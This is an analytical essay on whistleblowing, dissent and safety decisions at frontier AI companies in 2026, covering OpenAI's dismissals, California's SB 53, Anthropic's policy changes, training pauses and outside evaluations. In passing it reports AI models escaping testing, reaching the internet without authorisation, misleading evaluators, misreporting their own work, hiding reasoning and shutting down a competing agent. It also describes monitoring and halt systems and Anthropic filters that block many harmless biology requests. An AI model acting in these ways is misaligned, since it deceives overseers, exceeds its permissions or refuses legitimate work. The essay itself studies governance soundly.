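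Hirschman's distinction allows two predictions about loyal employees. They may speak up before they leave, because they want the company to improve and are reluctant to give up on it. In that case, most resignations should follow a series of internal objections. Or they may stay and keep quiet, because they expect things to get better or feel that criticism would be a betrayal. If so, managers will often learn of a complaint only when someone resigns over it.

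Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he left, whereas Jacob Coxon was not known for speaking up about safety before he resigned from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which is more common, because they rarely hear about objections from people who stay.

### Why people report wrongdoing or keep quiet

In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness-Loyalty Tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) describe five studies on whether people would report someone else's unethical behaviour. They expected fairness and loyalty to conflict, since reporting a colleague can seem fair to the victims but disloyal to the colleague.

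In the first study, people who valued fairness more highly than loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Two experiments then tested whether these values caused the difference, and participants led to put fairness first were more willing to report than those led to put loyalty first. In another study, people gave fairness as their reason when they recalled reporting something and loyalty when they recalled keeping quiet. In the last experiment, which measured behaviour in an online marketplace for small jobs, participants prompted to value fairness were more likely to report another worker.

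These experiments support Hirschman's second prediction, that loyalty can silence people. But reporting a stranger in an online marketplace carries almost no risk, while an AI researcher who speaks up may risk a career and a fortune in shares. An employee may also report a dangerous shortcut out of loyalty to the company's mission. That could explain why research on organisational identification, unlike these experiments, has found that people who feel more attached to their organisation tend to speak up more.

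*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis, combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people. It found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would blow the whistle than to whether they actually did. So if most staff at an AI company say in a survey that they would report a safety problem, that is a poor guide to how many will. The study also found that circumstances at work may be the best predictor of retaliation, which gives managers some power to prevent it.

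*Call on AI companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that three-quarters of people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting wrongdoing had first raised the matter internally. The share may differ among whistleblowers in general, because award winners are a small group whose reports proved useful. The figure still suggests that many outside complaints begin as internal ones that a company could have dealt with.

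### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed were barred from revealing that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell from a former employee's silence whether that person was content.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reports him saying that the shares he gave up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He still could not speak freely, because he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined.

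After the terms became public, Altman promised to fix them. A spokesperson said that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). In July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could illegally penalise people for taking concerns to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Altman for evidence of the changes. Grassley's staff had requested the company's employment agreements but not yet received them.

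The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 asked for more than an end to these contracts. Its 13 signatories were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic, and six of them stayed anonymous. Cointelegraph's *Former OpenAI, Anthropic employees call for ‘right to warn’ on AI risks* linked the letter to growing concern that companies were giving safety a lower priority. The signatories asked AI companies to:

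- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk;
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI has met the first request and part of the second. It has an anonymous reporting line, and its current policy protects staff who report to public authorities. But the main text of the policy does not protect staff who go public as a last resort. Whether OpenAI supports open criticism is harder to judge from documents, and that question became the subject of a public dispute in 2026.

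### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier companies published the next large staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One version of its page listed 1,171 signatures, and Nolan later reported more than 1,300. Jasmine Wang, a signatory who then worked at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies.

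So many signatures, most of them presumably from people with valuable shares, suggest that staff could publicly express concern about the pace of AI without much fear. They are weaker evidence that staff could oppose their managers, because many managers signed too. The signatories included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter.

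The signatories also asked little of the companies themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that their letter called for the ability to slow down, but not for a pause. They did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government stepped in.

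A company can endorse such a letter without changing its next launch. The 2024 letter, by contrast, asked companies to give up some control over what their staff disclosed. No chief executive of a frontier company signed it, and almost half of the people who signed withheld their names.

### Hubinger and Marks

In September 2026, two safety researchers publicly agreed with Coxon's warning while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". According to TheWrap, he considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

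Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior staff tend to be more concerned, and that many people at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". In his view, researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

Both men spoke frankly about a danger that could hurt Anthropic's reputation while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But neither said that Anthropic had mishandled a particular model. The episode shows that Anthropic tolerated alarming statements about AI from senior staff, but it isn't evidence of how the company would treat a junior tester who publicly accused it of ignoring a failed test.

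### Three dismissals at OpenAI

For a few weeks, OpenAI seemed equally tolerant. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, posted on September 11 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

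The most detailed account is a later Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. In August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal before he shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt took part in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation.

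On September 1, a news site reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Their use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement reproduced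 in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels to contact a third party. Wang says the stated reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

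The public record does not show whose account is right. OpenAI has not described the information or the further breach, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep those details private. The researchers know what they did, but they have an interest in how others see it. Their prominence in safety debates does not show why OpenAI dismissed them.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. But *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that he also says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal. That gave outsiders a specific claim to assess, which they lack in the 2026 case.

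### What fear could do to reporting

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage staff from speaking up, because employees act on what they believe happened. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. OpenAI says that "spirited and highly critical" debates take place there every day.

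The damage done by fear would depend partly on how many people can see a given problem. Suppose five testers notice a fault and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report falls to 67%. But if only one specialist can recognise the fault, the chance of a report falls from 50% to 20%. Fear also spreads between colleagues, so their decisions would not be independent, and the whole team might keep quiet.

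In an open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers believed they had followed "the working norms of the time". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. It met part of the request by listing approved employees in its November agreements with outside assessors, which is clearer than relying on an unwritten norm.

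### Where a worried employee can report

Employees who do not want to rely on informal debate can use their company's reporting channel or, in some cases, go to a public authority. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What it covers | Who receives the report | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety concerns | A good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | The compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | No known public figures |
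| OpenAI, misconduct | Breaches of law or company policy | A manager, compliance, HR, legal or security staff, or an anonymous line | No known public figures |
| Anthropic, policy breaches | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | A choice of recipients, including one who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy | No known public figures |
| California's SB 53, internal | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law | The company, which must share reports with its officers and directors every quarter | The law does not require public figures |
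| California's SB 53, external | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law | The state's attorney general or a federal authority | First official summary due from January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. If an employee credibly reports fraud, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. For a report about a dangerous model, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation.

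The difference makes sense because colleagues can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, and a compliance officer may not be able to settle the question. But a wrong decision could still pass the review if it followed the proper process. The review is more helpful to an employee whose warning never reached senior leaders than to one whose warning they considered and rejected.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In the 2026 version, the compliance team runs the anonymous line. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the campaign group AI Whistleblower Initiative, called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The comparison was limited because other companies disclosed little. *Call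 on AI companies* noted in 2025 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies, and that no major AI company had published data on how well its channels worked.

AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through the press. Without figures for internal reports, people outside the companies can't tell whether these insiders had tried official channels first.

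### What California's law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the state's AI transparency law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the company's response.

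The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, and involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that having to estimate such harm in advance may deter potential whistleblowers.

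A tester with a doubtful result shortly before launch might struggle to meet this standard. It would be easier to report that the company had skipped a test required by its safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report legal violations. But if the company says in its framework only that it "may consider" a delay, launching without delay doesn't violate the framework. Vague frameworks therefore leave staff with less to report, and they also give managers more discretion.

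LawAI points out that the law also doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire contractors to attack and test their models. Nor does it explicitly protect someone who goes public, even in an emergency. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, so an employee in Paris may have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

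Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy names a nonprofit evaluator as someone to whom employees can make protected disclosures. OpenAI's policy also lists disclosing information to third parties without authorisation and using unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct. An employee assigned to help an outside investigation therefore depends heavily on the company's instructions about what to share and how.

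The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court could therefore examine evidence that a company does not publish.

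The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. The concern is partly valid, since a model's design can be worth billions to a rival. But it applies less to confidential reports to an attorney general, which SB 53 exempts from public records requests.

### When disagreement does not change the decision

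Staff can speak freely and still have no effect. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security procedures and monitoring before AI agents escaped from testing. If so, fear did not stop those employees from reporting. To judge whether executives listened, one would need to know how specific the warnings were and what the executives did about them.

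Hirschman described how an organisation can weaken dissent by making room for it. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former official, he discussed members of President Lyndon Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as in-house critics. This let the doubters feel they had done their duty and everyone else feel that the government had heard both sides. But the critics' objections were predictable, so colleagues could discount them.

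A well-known pessimist at an AI company could end up in the same position. If a safety researcher says before every launch that the company is moving too fast, managers may stop asking whether this particular launch is different. Public warnings about extinction carry a similar risk, since a company can praise their honesty without making any decision about the danger.

A good decision-maker should not always give way to objections. Suppose staff object to 20 launches and are right about four of them. A company that overrules every objection releases four unsafe models, while one that accepts every objection delays 16 safe ones. A company that changes its mind four times could be listening well, or it could have stopped the wrong four launches. So counting objections, or even changed decisions, can't show whether a culture is healthy.

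A more useful record would set out each objection, who considered it, why they accepted or rejected it, and what later happened with the model. Someone outside the chain of command would have to check it, because managers may remember their reasons as better than they were. Few companies promise anything like this. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 safety frameworks they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors.

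## Do safety decisions hold when they cost a company its lead?

Managers can take an objection seriously and still override it because a rival is about to launch. A safety decision is reliable if the company would make the same one on the same evidence whether or not it cost the company its lead. If a tester with a doubtful result would get two weeks to check it in a quiet month, but not in the week a competitor releases a model, the decision isn't reliable, even if the company's own model turns out to be harmless. Reliable decisions can still be reckless, as they would be at a company that ignored every doubtful result.

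Anthropic would object that losing the lead is itself a safety risk, because a less careful company might take it. If so, a company can reasonably change a safety decision depending on how close its rivals are. But people outside the company need to know whether a published threshold will still apply when a rival is close, and they can't know if that depends on what the company's leaders think of the rival.

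Nobody can observe what a company would have decided without rivals. The best substitute is to compare decisions that required sacrifices of different sizes, and to ask what the company knew and gave up each time.

### Careful reviewers with a shared blind spot

Companies often reassure the public by citing how many people review a model. The protection those reviewers give depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

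Suppose four people review a model, and each misses a certain kind of flaw 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). Now suppose two thirds of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. In 20% of cases, the flaw falls in the blind spot and all four miss it. In the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses it one time in eight, so all four almost never miss it together. Overall, all four miss the flaw about 20% of the time, roughly 25 times as often as before, even though each reviewer still misses it 30% of the time.

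If four reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, and a shared blind spot means all four miss the same 20% or so, adding four more reviewers with that blind spot would still leave about 20% of flaws undetected. Replacing one of the original four with an outsider who also misses 30% of flaws, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the undetected share to about 6%. Even an outsider who missed half of all flaws would cut it to about 10%.

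The belief that the world is safer with one's own company in the lead could be a blind spot of this kind. Reviewers who share it might all give a worrying result a harmless explanation without feeling any pressure to do so. The outsider's advantage also depends on the decision rules, because it disappears if three colleagues can outvote the one person who saw the flaw.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

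Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, released on February 24, dropped that language, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research group GovAI.

The reasons Anthropic gave were mostly about other companies. One executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Neither reason implies the models had become less dangerous.

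The old promise already allowed exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both clauses were in a footnote. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the common impression that the promise was binding.

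Before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. A few commitments don't depend on other companies, such as keeping its current protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. For safeguards like these, the policy explicitly makes Anthropic's decision depend on its competitive position and what its rivals do, so the decision is unreliable in the sense used here.

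The old policy could also distort decisions by biasing the measurements behind them. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold might have required Anthropic to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, considers it an advantage that the company's new risk reports can't block anything, because staff have less reason to soften them.

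One later event fits Karnofsky's prediction. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese ITmedia report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests, the model Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent. The assessment Anthropic published was unflattering, but it didn't commit the company to anything expensive.

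A harder test came in the autumn. The earlier policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Version 3 has a single, higher threshold, a model that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In November the outside evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed. METR's estimate uses a different baseline period from the policy's, so it doesn't settle whether the threshold was met. But five days after the study appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected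 from future models.

Under version 3, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", but not to slow down.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund began with a similar view and softened it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would drop when it mattered. They still fault Anthropic for leaving out commitments that would be easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so we can't tell from this episode which it would have chosen. But the withdrawal shows that a frontier company may drop a written promise before keeping it would mean losing ground to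 competitors.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic's most expensive known precaution began in the same month, February 2026, when it first had models of the Mythos class. They were unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, if anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos, attackers would have had ways into nearly all the world's software, including every major operating system.

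Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected partners at first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. It made the models generally available in June. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in the meantime. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, he also admits Anthropic could have run the programme better.

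The public had to take Anthropic's word for much of this. But thezvi thought Anthropic was unlikely to be bluffing, because it had found many real bugs and had persuaded the world's largest technology and security firms to cooperate, and those firms would soon have noticed if it had invented the danger.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue and part of its lead before any disaster forces it to. But two things made this decision easier than others might be. Anthropic was several months ahead, so it could wait without falling behind. The danger was also easy to demonstrate, because a working attack on an operating system is hard to dispute. A suspicion that a model is hiding its intentions is much more open to interpretation, and so to motivated reasoning.

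A company also loses less of its lead by holding back a release than by holding back research, because its staff can keep using a model that customers can't buy. Anthropic's August risk report covered an unreleased model that employees were already using.

In Amodei's second example, Anthropic blocks requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, but its filters also stop many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how strict the filters are, and competitors advertise their more permissive models. Amodei, a former biologist, calls this very painful for the company and says it will continue. Anthropic loses some customers for as long as the filters stay in place, so it can't present this as a brief sacrifice made when it had time to spare. But Amodei doesn't say how much business the company loses.

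### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without authorisation, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google's cases dated from May, and it reported them in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had paused use of a model that only its staff were using and that was built to work for long periods on open-ended tasks. The model was valuable to the company and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI paused it because monitoring during everyday work revealed problematic behaviour that its tests had missed. By July 22, the company had restored limited access.

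OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) described a much larger interruption. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra. When OpenAI moved projects to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment research first.

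OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. A job that runs a model on 1,000 chips needs the equivalent of about 200 more for monitoring, which OpenAI could otherwise have used to train or run other models.

OpenAI told reporters that these measures were not simply a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That is partly fair, because OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be dangerous. But OpenAI's own account begins with the attack. Before the attack, the company had not monitored all the training runs and other work in which models could use tools, and that gap existed regardless of what it learned about Astra.

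The pause delayed the next product only briefly, if at all. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. The largest run, which would have contributed to later models, was delayed longer.

Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations.

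OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its safety case, an argument from evidence that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an automatic stop also failed, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had set a 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts. Either the response broke that rule or the alert had wrongly been given a lower rating.

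More impressively, OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, even though the fault had been exposed by one run. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI was also behind at the time, judging by thezvi's assessment in late September that Anthropic had a clear edge among the most powerful models. If competitive position had decided the matter, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop only the faulty run.

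OpenAI may instead have paused because it feared the consequences of another incident more than it feared falling further behind. It had already caused one international incident that summer, and a second would have brought lawsuits and perhaps new laws. If that fear explains the pause, then outside scrutiny can offset competition, but the pause is little evidence of what OpenAI would have done without that scrutiny.

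OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month is a limited test, because the company also had a commercial reason to do it. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work. Altman told CNBC that the decision was the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hoped to train future models from the same base, which would preserve part of its investment.

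### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WSOC-TV. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Version 3 of its policy did not require the delay.

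Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. And if Anthropic is really advancing twice as fast as before, it now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months.

Tech Trenches' critical essay *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay took place. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone will judge when its safety work is good enough. The essay also points out that the delay was not new, since Anthropic had told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had recently put off training a new base model for more than a month.

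That earlier disclosure helps Anthropic's case more than it hurts. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, and even the essay accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned buyers, just when it most wanted them to buy, that safety measures could slow it down. But the prospectus gave preventing theft of the model as the reason for the delay. Any company would want to do that for commercial reasons, so part of the delay would have made sense without a concern for safety.

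Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not penalize the company for the delay that day. However, index funds had to buy the shares by the close, so it's impossible to say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

Amodei announced a second measure that allows a more direct estimate of how competition affects safety decisions. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own. A law might need a longer period for other reasons, such as giving inspectors time to work, but much of the gap probably reflects Anthropic's concern about falling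 behind rivals that don't wait.

### Whether precautions came before harm

The table leaves out the change to Anthropic's policy, which was not a precaution.

| Decision | Timing | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, spring 2026 | Before any known attack using it | Most customers could see that they had no access |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | After its models had attacked another company | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
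| OpenAI pauses training again, September | After a model had reached the internet, with no serious damage reported | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Before release | The model did not appear |
| Anthropic delays a training run, November | Before any harm from that model, but after a summer of incidents | A line in the prospectus and Anthropic's later statements |

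Both companies held back products before the public came to harm, but OpenAI interrupted training only after something had gone wrong. One likely reason is that a release has a date, a review and customers who will complain, whereas a training run continues unless someone stops it. Training also matters more to a company's lead, because the company can make up for a late product with a better one but can't easily recover weeks in which its best researchers had no chips to use.

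The public record probably makes companies look more reactive than they are. If engineers at Google had noticed a weak sandbox in April and fixed it before any model escaped, there would have been no incident to report and perhaps no announcement. Still, an unannounced precaution can't reassure anyone outside the company.

A precaution is also weaker evidence of reliability when a company takes it after an attack. By then the evidence of danger is obvious and the company's reputation is already suffering, so it has less to lose by pausing. Restricting Mythos and delaying the November run are better evidence because Anthropic could have done otherwise without an immediate scandal. But Anthropic was at or near the front of the field both times, and there is no public example of a frontier company knowingly letting a rival overtake it for the sake of a precaution.

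### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. Mowshowitz headed his summary "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

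METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

METR could not verify that the models were aligned, which is the part of the claim that would still protect people once the models become stronger. The models' limited capability provides a safety margin, but Anthropic's own research is reducing it, and METR later estimated that this research has sped up. The November delay slows that reduction for a few weeks.

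METR had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and it covers a "highly capable" model. That label means, roughly, a model that could take over the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

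### What outside evaluators can change

The outsider in the example of the four reviewers corresponds to an evaluator who works inside a company but doesn't share its hopes. METR's November study shows how much such an evaluator can learn from internal access. Its team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research much, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi. After studying internal data, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times.

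Evaluators may still share blind spots with the companies. Joe Benton went from Anthropic's safety team to METR, and people who work on AI safety often share ideas about which dangers matter. An evaluator trained in aviation or banking might know less about models but add more to the review because they are less likely to share those blind spots, as with the weak outsider in the example.

OpenAI's outside evaluators will get some view of training, where precautions have tended to come late. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and the research group Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz doubts that either OpenAI or Anthropic has provided the access it promised, and thinks the reason is often trade secrets more than bad faith.

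An evaluator who finds a flaw still has to persuade the company to act on it. METR couldn't stop a training run at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Publicity gives evaluators some power, since companies care about their reputations. Amodei has compared METR's role at Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

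### OpenAI's safety cases and halt system

OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence so far about safety cases. The company's safety case was wrong, because the model did reach the internet. But OpenAI had written down its assumptions, which made it hard to deny that one had failed, and the company stopped related work as well as the faulty run. Without the document, someone could have dismissed the event as a minor leak and continued the work.

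Writing assumptions down helps less if the people writing them all share the same false belief. OpenAI's staff write the safety cases, and the company says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. A stronger process would give each safety case to someone whose job is to find flaws in it, and require an answer to each objection before the run starts. thezvi thinks OpenAI's plan might not be enough, but would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

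OpenAI also built a central halt system, which it calls the Control Room. According to IT之家, it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each project needing its own switch. This fixes a fault that appeared in September, when the automatic stop failed.

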